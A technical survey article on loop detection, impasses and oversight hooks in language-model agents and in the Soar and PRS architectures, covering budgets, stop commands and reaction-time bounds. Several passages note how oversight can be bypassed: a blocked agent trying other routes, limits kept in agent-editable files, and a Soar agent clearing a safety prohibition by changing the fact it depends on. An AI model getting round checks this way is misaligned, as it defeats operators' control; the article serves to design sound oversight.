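# Loop Detection and Impasse Handling in Language Model Agents

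## Loops, impasses and oversight hooks

Loop detection means recognizing that an autonomous program keeps repeating actions that achieve nothing. Impasse handling covers what happens when the program's knowledge does not settle the next step. From the 1980s on, designers of cognitive architectures, general programs meant to reproduce the structure of human thinking, built in explicit mechanisms for both. Soar, one of the best known, sorts impasses into types and creates a subproblem for each impasse. These mechanisms matter again because developers now run agents on large language models (LLMs), and such an agent may work for an hour and change dozens of files without a person reading each step. An agent in a loop wastes money and may repeat a harmful action. A person can naturally step in when software detects the loop, so the old mechanisms are relevant to whether people can interrupt,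 redirect or stop the new agents.

### The agent cycle

An agent is a program that repeatedly lets a model choose an action, carries the action out and feeds back the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output (the observation) to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request.

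Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the cycle through a small task, fixing the failing tests for auth.ts. In the first turn, the model calls the shell to run the test suite, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the suite again, and all three tests pass. The fourth turn contains only a sentence reporting the fix, so the run ends. The ordered record of these actions and observations is the run's trajectory.

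Nothing in this basic cycle checks whether the work is going well. GitHub's *agent loop*, a page of developer documentation, describes the program that runs the tools as "purely mechanical" and leaves the decision to stop to the model. Anthropic's kit for building agents sets no limit on turns or cost unless the developer adds one. The model's only record of earlier calls is what the prompt contains. When the prompt nears the model's size limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which can omit the fact that an action has already failed.

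When an agent works on a failing test, it is reasoning at the object level. Judging whether its last five edits brought it closer to a fix, and whether it should continue, is meta-level reasoning. Engineers separated the two levels long before language models existed. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces the idea to autonomic computing, a field of self-managing systems, whose cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution let designers build the control machinery separately from the parts it managed. In an LLM agent, the meta level can be a few lines of harness code, a second model, a person, or the same model commenting on its own progress in the same stream of text as its work.

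### What counts as a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a paper on training agents out of repetition, give a definition that a program can apply directly. Call the agent's tool call at step t aₜ and the observation that comes back oₜ. A function κ normalises the call, so that differences of formatting do not count. The signature of the step is the pair

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ).

Step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, and a trajectory loops if it contains at least one repeat. In one example, an agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent runs the same search three times without marking anything and gets the same coordinates each time, so the last two searches are repeats.

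The signature should include the observation because repeating a call can be useful. In Anthropic's example, the agent runs the test suite twice, and the second run shows that the edit worked. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a cruder rule based only on the call. His sample code fingerprints the tool name and arguments and stops the run when the same fingerprint occurs twice among the last five calls. Anthropic's successful run consists of a test, two reads, an edit and a test. If the two test commands are identical, Roitman's rule ends the run as stuck on the fifth call, just as the tests pass.

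Chen and colleagues' signature avoids that mistake but still leads to smaller ones. If the edit had not helped and the second test run had produced exactly the same output as the first, the signatures would match and the definition would count a repeat, even though the agent had learned that its edit failed. The definition can also miss a real loop, for example when a test runner prints the elapsed time, which makes the observation slightly different on every run. An overseer cares about stretches of the trajectory in which actions recur and bring neither new information nor a change of state, and the signature is an easily computed approximation to that.

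### Four ways to be stuck

A coding agent trying to fix one failing test is in an exact loop if it runs the test, gets the failure, and runs the test again without making an edit. The signature rule catches this at the second run.

The agent may instead cycle among several actions. For example, it changes a rounding rule, which fixes the test but breaks another, then restores the old rule, which brings back the first failure, and then changes the rule again. No two consecutive actions are identical, so a detector that compares only neighbouring steps misses the pattern, but one that compares each step with all earlier steps finds it on the second pass. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent trajectories, defines such patterns by the state of the environment. A cycle is a path that leaves a state and returns to exactly the same one, with no smaller cycle inside it. A loop is the same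 cycle repeated immediately. The distinction is sensible because an agent that undoes a bad edit has completed a cycle but done nothing wrong, and it enters a loop only if it makes and undoes the same edit again.

A stalled agent makes no progress, but it doesn't literally repeat itself. For example, it adds a log line, renames a variable, catches a different exception and rewrites the function. The test still fails, but with a slightly different message each time, so every signature is new. Roitman suggests also checking whether the agent's state has stayed the same for some number of steps, but here the files change at every step. Detecting a stall requires a measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests, and many tasks have no reliable one. An agent that fixes a hard bug on its tenth attempt also looks stalled for the first nine.

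An agent reaches an impasse when its knowledge does not settle what to do next or how to do it. For example, a test may need a database password that the agent does not have, or it may conflict with the written specification when nothing in the project settles which is right. An impasse can happen at the first step, before there is anything to repeat. Soar registers an impasse directly when its decision procedure fails to select an action. An LLM agent has no equivalent event, since the model returns some text at every call. That text may be a question to the user, which is the good outcome, but it may also be a guessed password, a rewritten test or the start of a loop. In those cases, the impasse becomes visible only through its consequences.

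### Why detectors need budgets

No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will finish. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a work on law, logic and computation, sketches the classic proof by contradiction. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes, and halts if it is no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

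*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the difficulty is only in detecting programs that never stop. A monitor can simulate a program and report when it stops. If the program never stops, the monitor never reports anything, because it cannot tell an endless run from a long one at any point.

The theorem applies to LLM agents even though each model call ends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) notes that ordinary software cuts off a language model's output after a fixed number of steps, but that it may be undecidable whether an agent running such a model in a loop ever halts. A coding agent can also write and run any kind of program, so questions about the agent's behaviour include questions about how those programs behave.

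The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so analysis can still be useful. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads an agent's source code and looks for paths that can repeat costly actions without an effective bound. They ran it on 6,549 projects and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them. In one, the code kept querying the model as long as its replies requested a web search. Such a loop usually ends when the model stops requesting searches, but Hou and colleagues do not count this as a bound because the exit depends on the model's output. They also require a limit to cover the path that repeats. A cap on retries within one step, for example, does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting the step. Their tool excludes stalls that nobody could infer from the code.

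A budget gives the guarantee that a detector cannot. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states the reason as a short theorem. If a run starts with a budget R, every step costs at least c, and nothing refills the budget, then the number of steps N satisfies

N ≤ R / c.

An agent with a five-dollar budget that spends at least two cents a step stops after at most 250 steps, whatever the model writes. The guarantee fails if some steps are free or the budget is replenished, and real harnesses have both exceptions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent harnesses, reports that Hermes, an open-source agent, allows 90 iterations by default but gives back those that execute code, so a run made up only of such calls may never reach the limit. In Anthropic's kit, if a user message is still waiting when a run hits its turn limit, the message starts a new turn and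 the count restarts at zero.

A budget also ignores whether the agent is making progress. It can stop an agent that was one edit from success, and it lets an agent in an exact loop use up every step. Developers therefore combine a budget with a loop detector. Roitman's model of an agent loop allows 50 steps and checks after each one whether the task is done, whether the last three steps brought any progress and whether the budget has run out. If there was no progress or the budget has run out, it saves the state and hands the task to a person. The budget still ends the run if the detector misses a loop, and catching a loop saves most of the budget.

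Exact detection is possible when the number of states is finite and a monitor can read them. An agent on a four-by-four grid, whose state is only its position, must revisit a square by its sixteenth move. If its next move depends only on the square, it will then repeat itself forever, and a list of visited squares is enough to prove it. *TIDE*'s definition of a cycle suits such puzzles. An agent working on a live website or a company's servers has no such list, because other people change the environment while it works and it sees only what its tools return. Its history is also part of its state, because its next action depends on the whole prompt, which grows at every step. The number of possible prompts is finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them, it is about 10 to the power of 500,000, which is too large for waiting for an exact recurrence to be useful.

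### Judging an oversight hook

An oversight hook is a defined point in an agent's operation where something outside the agent can inspect, redirect or stop it. A loop detector or a budget can provide one. How much an operator can rely on the hook depends on four questions.

The model itself, the harness, a second model or a person watching the screen may detect that a run is stuck. *Harness Engineering* found no automatic detector of stuck runs in Codex, so the model or the user has to detect them. In OpenCode, another of the eleven systems, the harness detects identical calls and the user decides whether they are a fault. A model's report of its own impasse may draw on information that is unavailable to any outside rule, but it depends on the same reasoning that has gone wrong.

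Oversight hooks differ in whether they can act before a tool call runs. Anthropic's kit lets a developer attach a function that inspects each call and can block it beforehand. Roitman's sample harness executes the calls first and checks for loops afterwards. The order hardly matters if the repeated call reads a file, but if it sends a payment, a harness that checks afterwards will have sent the second payment before it detects the loop.

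An oversight hook is stronger if the agent cannot alter or ignore it. The model may ignore a warning in the prompt, but a block in the harness does not depend on the model's agreement. Anthropic's blocking functions, for example, run in the developer's own process, outside the text that the model reads and writes. Even so, blocking one call leaves other routes open. Anthropic notes that the model typically tries a different approach after a refusal, which is useful if the call was a mistake but worrying if the block was meant to prevent the action by any route. A limit stored in a file that the agent can edit is weaker still.

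A limit can stop a run before its work is finished. With a limit of two turns, Anthropic's example run stops before the edit and leaves auth.ts unchanged. A halt in the middle of a database migration could leave the data in neither the old form nor the new. When a run hits a limit, Anthropic's kit returns an error to the calling program instead of a final answer. The error includes the limit that was hit, the cost, the number of turns and an identifier the developer can use to resume the session. The developer's code determines whether a person is notified.

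## Soar: typed impasses, substates and depth limits

When Soar reaches an impasse, it opens a substate, a subordinate problem in which it can look for a way out. It creates subgoals only when its rules cannot settle a decision. Any such decision can become a goal, a property that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) call universal subgoaling. Their paper, *Soar*, describes an early version of the architecture, which dates from 1982. They ran it on small puzzles and on about a quarter of R1, an industrial program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation.

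### The decision cycle

A Soar program is a set of if-then rules that read and change a working memory, which holds the current state of the problem. An operator is a step that changes the state. The Soar manual uses the blocks world as an example, in which three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table and the goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. Six operators are possible at the start because each block can go on either of the other two.

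Soar runs through the same five phases in every decision cycle:

1. Input: new data from sensors enter working memory.
2. Proposal: every rule whose conditions match fires, in parallel with the others. Some rules draw inferences, such as that block C is clear. Others propose operators or compare the proposals. Firing continues in rounds until no more rules start or stop matching, which Soar's developers call quiescence.
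3. Decision: a fixed procedure selects one operator, or registers an impasse and creates a substate.
4. Application: rules that match the selected operator fire and change the state.
5. Output: commands go to the outside world, for example to a robot's arm.

If Soar cannot choose an operator, it detects the impasse in the decision phase, before any operator changes the state or sends a command. A check triggered by the impasse would therefore run before the action.

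### How preferences lead to an impasse

Rules influence the choice of operator by adding preferences. A rule can mark an operator as acceptable, which makes it a candidate, or as required, rejected, prohibited, best, worst or indifferent. It can also rank one operator as better or worse than another. The decision procedure contains no task knowledge and only processes these preferences in a fixed order.

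Soar's decision procedure first looks for required operators. If there is exactly one and no rule prohibits it, the procedure selects it. If there are none, the procedure collects the acceptable operators and removes any that a rule prohibits or rejects. If one remains, the procedure selects it. If several remain, it drops every candidate that is worse than another candidate. Next it keeps only the operators marked best, if there are any, and then drops those marked worst, unless that would leave nothing. If more than one operator is left and the rules have declared them mutually indifferent, it picks one, at random by default.

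If one operator is marked "better" than another that is marked "best", the first beats the second, because Soar applies the comparison filter before the "best" filter. The manual acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but explains that knowledge about two operators should outweigh knowledge about one.

An impasse arises when this procedure cannot return a single operator, or when the operator it returned cannot be carried out at once.

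| Impasse | What has happened | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several operators remain and no preference separates them | A preference that favours one, eliminates the others or makes them all indifferent |
| Conflict | Rules rank two operators in opposite orders | A preference that requires one operator, or rejects or prohibits the alternatives |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators at once, or require and prohibit the same one | Withdrawal of the clashing preferences |
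| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator, or other rules reject every proposal | A new proposal |
| Operator no-change | No rule applies the selected operator, or it is still selected at the next decision | Rules that apply it, make its proposal lapse or bring in a preferred alternative |

In both a tie and indifference, several operators are available and none is ahead, but indifference means the program has been told that none is better. Soar's *Planning and Learning*, a chapter of the official tutorial, advises programmers to declare operators indifferent only if they know this, and not because they don't know which is best. The blocks-world program that comes with Soar declares all its moves indifferent, so it chooses at random and never reaches a tie. Because the declaration is a single equals sign in the code, a programmer can switch off the most informative impasse by accident,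 and the program will then guess wherever a tie would have revealed a gap in its knowledge.

Adding preferences cannot resolve a constraint failure. Suppose a task rule requires moving block B, and a safety rule prohibits any move while a person's hand is near the blocks. The procedure tests for required operators first and stops there, so no ranking added later has any effect. Soar can continue only if one of the two preferences no longer applies, for example because the person has moved their hand away. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, writes that additional preferences can always eliminate an impasse in operator selection, if necessary by making new copies of the tied operators. But his list of impasses omits constraint failure, and his statement agrees with the manual on ties and conflicts.

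No other preference can override a prohibition, which is useful for safety. But according to the manual, a substate can end a constraint failure by causing the conflicting preferences to retract, and the architecture does not favour withdrawing the requirement over withdrawing the prohibition. If the safety rule depends on a fact that the agent's own rules can change, the agent may resolve the impasse by changing that fact.

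Operator no-change is the hardest impasse type to interpret. It can mean that the program has no rules for carrying out the operator. Laird points out that it can also mean the operator started a physical action that takes several cycles, in which case the agent should usually just wait. If every operator no-change alerted an overseer, a robot crossing a room would trigger many alerts. Abstract operators would trigger more. A program that selects "fetch" normally has no rule that fetches in one step, so it reaches an impasse and works out the smaller steps in a substate. Soar programs routinely break tasks down this way, so an impasse often doesn't indicate a problem.

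### From a tie to a learned rule

In the blocks world, suppose a programmer removes the indifferent preferences and adds a rule that rejects any move not onto C while C is clear, because C belongs at the bottom. The only candidates left are moving A onto C and moving B onto C. No preference separates them, so the decision procedure returns a tie.

Soar then creates a substate that contains the type of impasse, the two tied operators and a link to the state above, called the superstate. Soar uses the same process in the substate as in the superstate, with rules that propose, compare and apply operators. Laird contrasts this with architectures such as MIDCA, which have separate modules for reasoning about reasoning.

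The tutorial's general rules for this situation propose an operator called evaluate-operator for each tied candidate and mark these evaluations as indifferent. Laird and colleagues explain that otherwise, choosing which candidate to evaluate first would cause another tie, and so on without end. If Soar picks the evaluation of "A onto C", it reaches an operator no-change impasse because no rule can produce an evaluation directly, and a second substate opens below the first.

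In the second substate, the rules copy the blocks and try the move on the copy. The copy has to be deep enough that the trial doesn't change the real state. In the tutorial's Water Jug problem, where the program measures out water with a three-gallon and a five-gallon jug, a copy one level deep still points to the original jugs, so filling a jug in the trial also fills the real one. The programmer has to specify a copy two levels deep.

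The programmer also needs a rule for judging the outcome, such as a simple count of the blocks in their final position. "A onto C" scores 1 because only C is in place afterward, while "B onto C" scores 2 because both B and C are. The general rules turn these scores into a preference for "B onto C" over "A onto C". Because this preference concerns operators in the superstate, it counts as a result, and Soar keeps it when the substate disappears. The decision procedure can now select "B onto C", so Soar deletes both levels of deliberation and makes the move.

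With learning switched on, Soar also saves the solution as a new rule, called a chunk. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find the superstate facts the result depended on. These facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. Variables replace the internal labels of particular objects. In this example, the chunk would be roughly: if C is clear and in place, and the program has proposed moving either A or B onto it, prefer the block that belongs there. The next time the situation comes up, the chunk fires during the proposal phase, so there is no tie.

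The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* adds that Soar builds the chunk as soon as the result appears, without waiting for the impasse to end, and that learning is off by default. It also reports that an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4, most of them tied to particular digits, but only 8 in version 9.6, whose learning algorithm tracks why each rule matched and can therefore generalise further.

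A chunk preserves mistakes in the reasoning behind it. The tutorial has an example from the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a boat must carry three of each across a river without cannibals outnumbering missionaries on either bank. The program tried moving one missionary alone, found that this led to failure, and learned to reject any move that took one missionary. It therefore also rejected moving one missionary and one cannibal together, which was on the way to the solution, so the run could stop partway. The cause was a missing test in the programmer's rules. In another version, the programmer scored each state by how many people had reached the far bank. This made the search much faster with learning off but hurt performance with learning on, because chunks preserved the cases in which the score was misleading.

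Learning also reduces the number of impasses an overseer can expect. Each chunk removes the impasse that produced it, so an experienced agent no longer stops to deliberate in situations where it once did. This saves time if the chunk is sound, but an overgeneral chunk leads the agent to make the wrong choice without raising the impasse that would have let someone inspect the choice.

### Who resolves an impasse

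The ways to resolve an impasse listed in the Soar manual include asking an outside agent for advice and searching through the consequences of each option. The architecture does not restrict what a program does in a substate or prioritize asking, so a person will hear about a tie only if the programmer has written rules to ask the question and read the answer.

A Soar substate has no sensor or motor buffers of its own. Laird explains that all input and output must pass through the top state so that reasoning there can monitor it. A programmer could therefore add a rule to the top state that checks every outgoing command, no matter how deep the substate that produced it.

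Laird and colleagues describe 52 general default rules that gave the early Soar system reasonable behaviour when it had no task knowledge. If the program evaluated the tied operators and still could not separate them, one of these rules declared them all indifferent, and Soar picked one at random. Laird's 2022 account also allows a program to monitor the clock in a substate and settle for a random decision when time is short. Choosing at random is harmless in a sliding-tile puzzle. In a program that sends payments or deletes files, it is a good idea to ask a person when evaluation doesn't break the tie, and the designer has to replace the default to make that happen.

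### When the facts change under a substate

An impasse is resolved only when work in the substate produces a result that lets the state above select a new operator, and only then has Soar learned something it can keep.

Soar eliminates an impasse when events make it irrelevant. In the manual's example, an agent is deciding whether to move block A or block B onto C when a child throws A out of a window. The rule that proposed moving A no longer matches, so only one candidate remains and the decision procedure selects it. Soar drops the substate and learns nothing from it. Soar does the same if a higher-level decision makes the choice irrelevant.

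In other cases the question is still unresolved, but the reasoning about it is out of date. Soar then regenerates the impasse by deleting the substate and creating a new one. To detect when this is necessary, it has to track what the reasoning relied on.

Soar retracts most inferences, such as "C is clear", as soon as the rule behind them stops matching. But changes made by applying an operator have to persist. Moving a block onto C requires that C be clear, and the move makes this false, so the change would undo itself immediately if it depended on its own conditions. Persistent facts can therefore remain after the reasons for them no longer hold. The manual describes an exploration robot that commits to a distant destination partly because of its power reserves, which then fail. If nothing updates the state in which the program made the decision, the robot continues as if it were fully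 charged.

Soar's remedy is the Goal Dependency Set, a list it keeps for each substate. Whenever a rule creates a persistent fact in the substate, Soar adds to the list the facts in higher states that the rule tested. If the rule tested an intermediate inference, Soar traces that inference back to the higher-state facts behind it. If any fact on the list later changes, Soar deletes the substate, its contents and any deeper substates. Suppose the deliberation about the tower has stored a persistent score that depends on C being clear. If someone puts a cup on C, Soar deletes the whole substate, including the score. The deliberation would continue if someone moved a chair across the room, because no rule that created a persistent fact tested the chair.

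Soar discards a whole substate when one fact it depends on changes. According to the manual, formal and empirical analysis suggested that this takes less computation than finding the particular assumption that failed. Designers therefore have to make sure that operators inside a substate can start again from the beginning, and store anything the agent needs to remember for longer in the top state.

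This mechanism gives people a way to redirect a Soar agent in the middle of its reasoning. New input arrives at the top state, and in each phase Soar processes states from oldest to newest, so a change at the top can remove a stack of substates before any of their rules fire again. But the change has to affect a fact that the reasoning used, or lead to a different choice higher up. A message to abandon the tower has no effect if no rule matches it. Laird also notes that deleting a substate does not retract a motor command it has already issued as part of a higher-level operator.

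### Run limits and the stop command

Soar also has limits that apply regardless of what the rules contain. The Soar command reference lists the following settings.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| max-elaborations | 100 | Ends the proposal or application phase after this many rounds of rule firing, prints a warning and goes on to the next phase |
| max-goal-depth | 23 or 100 | Halts Soar when the stack of states reaches this depth |
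| max-nil-output-cycles | 15 | Ends a "run until output" command after this many cycles without output |
| max-dc-time | 0 (no limit) | Stops Soar at the end of the output phase if the decision cycle took at least this long |
| wait-snc | Off | When on, repeats the cycle at a state no-change without creating a substate |

The limit on elaborations guards against rules that undo each other, such as one that fires in one round and retracts in the next. The feature is old, and Laird and colleagues already mention a typical value of 100. When Soar reaches the limit, it issues a warning and continues. If the limit cuts off the proposal phase, the decision procedure uses the preferences that exist at that point, and a rule that would have rejected the winning operator may not have fired yet. The warning is therefore worth checking, though in some programs it only means that the limit is too low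 for legitimate work.

The reference page gives the depth limit as 23 in its tables and 100 in its text. The Soar kernel's source code for version 9.3.2, from 2012, has 100, so the text may be out of date. Look-ahead uses up depth quickly because each imagined move takes one substate for the tie and another for trying out the move. A limit of 23 therefore leaves room for only about ten moves, while 100 allows nearly fifty. An operator who relies on this limit should set it explicitly.

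The summary table on the same page lists max-nil-output-cycles as causing an impasse, but the explanation below it describes a stop, and the source code matches the explanation. After 15 cycles without output, the kernel counts an output as if one had occurred, which satisfies the command to run until the next output. But a program started in the ordinary way can run indefinitely without producing output.

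The time limit cannot interrupt a cycle that runs too long, because the kernel checks the elapsed time only after the output phase, when any command from that cycle has already gone out. If a cycle never finished, the kernel would never reach the check. The limit on elaborations prevents one cause of this, endless rounds of rule firing, but it doesn't limit how long a single round takes.

The wait-snc setting is meant for models of expert behaviour, in which having nothing to do can be normal. With it on, a state no-change does not produce an impasse, and the agent idles until something changes. This avoids needless substates, but it makes an agent that is waiting for its next job look the same as one that lacks the knowledge to continue.

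A person can end a run with the stop command, which sets a flag in the kernel that makes Soar stop at what the reference calls a "safe" point and return control to the user. The command stops all running agents unless the user restricts it to one. According to Marinier's *Debugging guidance*, the agent halts at a set place in the decision cycle, which the user can change. The default is just before the application phase, so a stopped agent has typically chosen an operator but not yet applied it, and a supervisor can inspect the choice first. The debugger that Marinier describes also lets a user set a breakpoint on a single rule, which could serve as a hook for one particular kind of action.

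"Safe" here means that the kernel finishes its current work and leaves Soar's working memory consistent, but a robot arm that received a command in the previous cycle may still be moving. According to the command reference, a user may also be unable to interrupt an agent from the command line if a graphical interface does not regularly process pending input. In that case the stop request never reaches the kernel, regardless of the agent's rules.

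### Bottomless stacks and circles

Soar needs a depth limit because its response to an impasse can lead to another impasse. If no rule proposes an operator in the top state, Soar registers a state no-change and opens a substate linked to the top state. If no rule proposes an operator there either, Soar opens another substate below it, linked in the same way. Laird and colleagues warn that without default rules or other task knowledge, this series of impasses can continue endlessly. Their default rules stopped the series by rejecting a choice higher up, so that the program would try another path, and by halting if the top goal could not proceed. The current command reference lists inadvertent state no-change impasses as one reason for max-goal-depth.

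An endless stack is easy to notice because its depth grows with every cycle, but a program that keeps selecting operators in a circle is much harder to catch. Suppose one blocks-world rule marks "A onto B" as best whenever both blocks are clear and on the table, because A on B is part of the goal. Another marks "A onto the table" as best whenever A sits on B and B is not yet on C, because B has to be free before it can move. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they make the program put A on B and take it off again forever. Soar detects missing or conflicting knowledge, but its decision procedure finds neither here, because every cycle has exactly one winning operator, which applies at once and changes the state.

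None of the limits helps, because the stack stays one level deep, each phase takes only a few rounds of firing, and every cycle is short. If the program controls a real arm, it also produces plenty of output.

The tutorial shows the same weakness in look-ahead search. The Water Jug program often returned to a state it had already simulated and raised an identical tie deeper in the stack. Soar does not keep track of all earlier states, so the programmer has to add rules that do. Two rules give each state a list of all the states above it, and a third marks a new state as a failure if its jugs hold the same amounts as those in a state on the list. This works because simulated states remain on the stack during the search. It does not catch a loop of real moves, because each move in the top state overwrites the previous amounts.

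Laird and colleagues had two rules against repetition in the early system. The first rejected an operator that had already produced a result in the same state, on the assumption that it would produce the same result again. That assumption holds for a puzzle inside the program, but not for an agent that reruns a test after someone else has changed the code. The second rule, written for a sliding-tile puzzle, gave a "worst" preference to any move that would undo the previous one. This rule would not break the loop with A and B under the current order of filters, because "A onto the table" is the only operator marked best and the procedure selects it before checking "worst" preferences.

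Random choice offers some protection against infinite loops. Laird and colleagues note that their default search avoids them because it chooses at random between competing operators, and the blocks-world program that comes with Soar eventually builds the tower for the same reason. The loop with A and B has no random step, because the rules always select one operator. Current versions of Soar can store a snapshot of the top state at the end of every decision, and a programmer could write rules that search these snapshots for a repeated arrangement of blocks. Without such rules, the program moves block A back and forth until it has made the number of decisions the user requested or someone issues the stop command.

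## The Procedural Reasoning System: bounded reaction time and plan reconsideration

Soar checks its time limit only at the end of a decision cycle, so the person running it can't know in advance how long a change in the outside world will go unnoticed. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) puts an upper bound on that delay. Researchers at SRI International developed it in the 1980s for machines that have to act while conditions change. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) contrast PRS with the usual planning programs of the time, which worked out a whole course of action before taking the first step.

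Researchers applied PRS to a robot and, in more detail, to the space shuttle's reaction control system, the thrusters that control which way the shuttle points. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, write that astronauts dealt with faults in this system by following written procedures. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, add that at least four mission controllers watched it throughout a normal flight. The researchers turned the procedures into PRS plans and ran them against a simulator, where the program detected and recovered from most of the possible faults, including leaks, failed jets and broken sensors.

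### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

PRS follows the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model, which builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on action (Cariani, *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*). Beliefs are what an agent takes to be true, desires are the conditions it aims to bring about, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. A BDI agent treats most of its earlier choices as settled, because reconsidering every choice at every step would leave it little time to act.

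PRS has a component for each of these, and a library of plans:

- The database holds the current beliefs, such as the fact that a certain valve is closed. Sensor readings go into it, and so do the program's own conclusions.
- Goals are conditions to achieve, maintain or test for.
- Knowledge Areas (KAs) are plans that people have written beforehand. The body of a KA is a graph of subgoals, which can include branches and loops. Its invocation condition specifies the event that triggers it and what else has to be true.
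- The intention structure holds the plans the program has chosen to carry out. One intention consists of a plan and all the subplans it is currently using. Intentions can be ordered, and one that comes later has to wait until the earlier one is finished or dropped.

The interpreter, the fixed program that runs all this, repeats one cycle:

1. It takes in new facts, goals and messages.
2. It compares them with the invocation conditions and lists the plans that apply.
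3. It stores this list as a new belief, which can trigger metalevel KAs, plans that operate on the program's own beliefs, goals and intentions. It then lists those, and continues until no further plan applies.
4. It picks one plan at random from the last list that had anything in it. A plan for a subgoal joins the intention that needs it, and any other plan becomes a new intention at the front.
5. It takes one step of an intention at the front, which means either performing a primitive action or posting a new subgoal.

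The random choice in the fourth step is only a fallback. If a metalevel plan applies, it is the plan on the last list, so the interpreter runs it to choose among the ordinary plans.

*Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* gives an example in which the order of tasks matters. Two copies of PRS ran the shuttle application. RCS held the fault procedures, and INTERFACE read the sensors and handled the valves. Suppose a pressure sensor on a propellant tank jams at 170 psi while a second sensor on the same tank correctly reads 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and RCS asks INTERFACE for the pressure to check whether the alarm is genuine. At the same time, the disagreement between the sensors triggers a plan in INTERFACE for finding the faulty one. If INTERFACE answered the request first, it would average the two readings and report about 207 psi.

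The programmers marked certain plans as safety handlers, including the one that tests sensors. A metalevel plan runs whenever more than one plan applies, and it puts the safety handlers first. INTERFACE therefore tests the sensors, ignores the jammed one and reports 245 psi, and RCS concludes that the alarm was false.

Metalevel plans can themselves cause an infinite loop. In the simplified interpreter that Ingrand and Georgeff print, the third step can repeat without limit. The shuttle's metalevel plan avoids this because it applies only to lists with at least two entries, so it doesn't trigger itself again once it is the only entry. If a programmer added a second plan with the same condition, the two plans would always form a list of two, which would trigger both again, and the interpreter would never reach the fifth step.

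### Why the reaction time has a bound

The interpreter matches plans by unification only, without drawing inferences. Unification looks for values for the variables in a pattern that make it identical to a stored expression. For example, the pattern "valve X is closed" matches the belief "valve 1 is closed" if X stands for valve 1. A plan that triggers on "the tank is overpressurized" will not respond to a reading of 320 psi until another plan has derived that belief from the reading. This restriction gives matching a known maximum duration, which would be impossible if the interpreter had to work out everything its beliefs imply.

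The interpreter's default decisions also take bounded time. Choosing at random and putting a new intention at the front are both quick. Another default saves more time. Once PRS has chosen a way to achieve a goal, it doesn't look at alternatives unless that way fails, even if a better one has become available.

For decisions that need more deliberation, the system uses metalevel plans, which can be arbitrarily complex. The interpreter executes them one primitive step at a time, like any other plan, and checks for new events after each step. It can therefore detect a new alarm even during a long deliberation about which valve to close.

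Georgeff and Ingrand state a formula for the longest delay before PRS notices an event, and their 1990 paper derives it. Let p be the longest time that any primitive action takes, n the largest number of events that can occur in a second, and t the longest time the interpreter needs to find the plans that apply to one event. In the worst case, an event occurs just as the longest action begins. The interpreter has to finish that action and then process every event that has arrived in the meantime. If the total delay is ΔR, up to n·ΔR events can occur during it, each taking time t, so

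ΔR = p + n·ΔR·t, and therefore ΔR = p / (1 − nt).

This holds only if t is less than 1/n, meaning the interpreter processes events faster than they arrive. Suppose the longest action takes 0.1 seconds and matching takes 0.02 seconds per event. At ten events a second, PRS detects each one within 0.125 seconds. At forty, the bound rises to 0.5 seconds. At fifty, there is no bound, because events arrive as fast as the interpreter can process them.

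The guarantee depends on the length of primitive actions and the rate of events, neither of which the interpreter controls. Programmers define the primitive actions, and if a single action contains a ten-minute computation, the bound exceeds ten minutes. The event rate depends on the environment and may be highest when several components fail together, which is when a fast reaction matters most. Georgeff and Ingrand acknowledge that the system may fall behind when the event rate exceeds the limit.

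The bound on reaction time also covers only how long PRS takes to notice an event. Ingrand and Georgeff distinguish this from response time, which runs until the program has dealt with the event. They say that PRS cannot guarantee a bound on response time in general, because a metalevel plan may deliberate indefinitely. They suggest that programmers either restrict the application to decision procedures that finish within a fixed time or write a scheduler, a metalevel plan with its own time limit that can suspend any other task and start handling the event with whatever partial conclusions are available.

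In a six-minute test with a sensor failure, a regulator failure and a leak, the program detected events after a few sixtieths of a second on average, and always within a second. The response times were hard to interpret because many shuttle procedures include deliberate waits, such as waiting for an astronaut to flip a switch.

The same bound could apply to a person's order to stop if the order reaches the database as an event and matches the invocation condition of some plan. PRS would finish the primitive action in progress before it detected the order. It would then choose at random between the stop plan and any other plans triggered in the same cycle, unless a metalevel plan gave the stop plan priority. Since metalevel plans can reorder or suspend any intention, a badly written one could also delay the stop even if PRS detected the order promptly.

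### Waiting and giving up

An intention in PRS is active, suspended or conditionally suspended. An active intention can run as soon as it reaches the front. A suspended intention is still a commitment, but it has no set time to run and stays suspended until something explicitly reactivates it. A conditionally suspended intention becomes active again when a stated condition holds.

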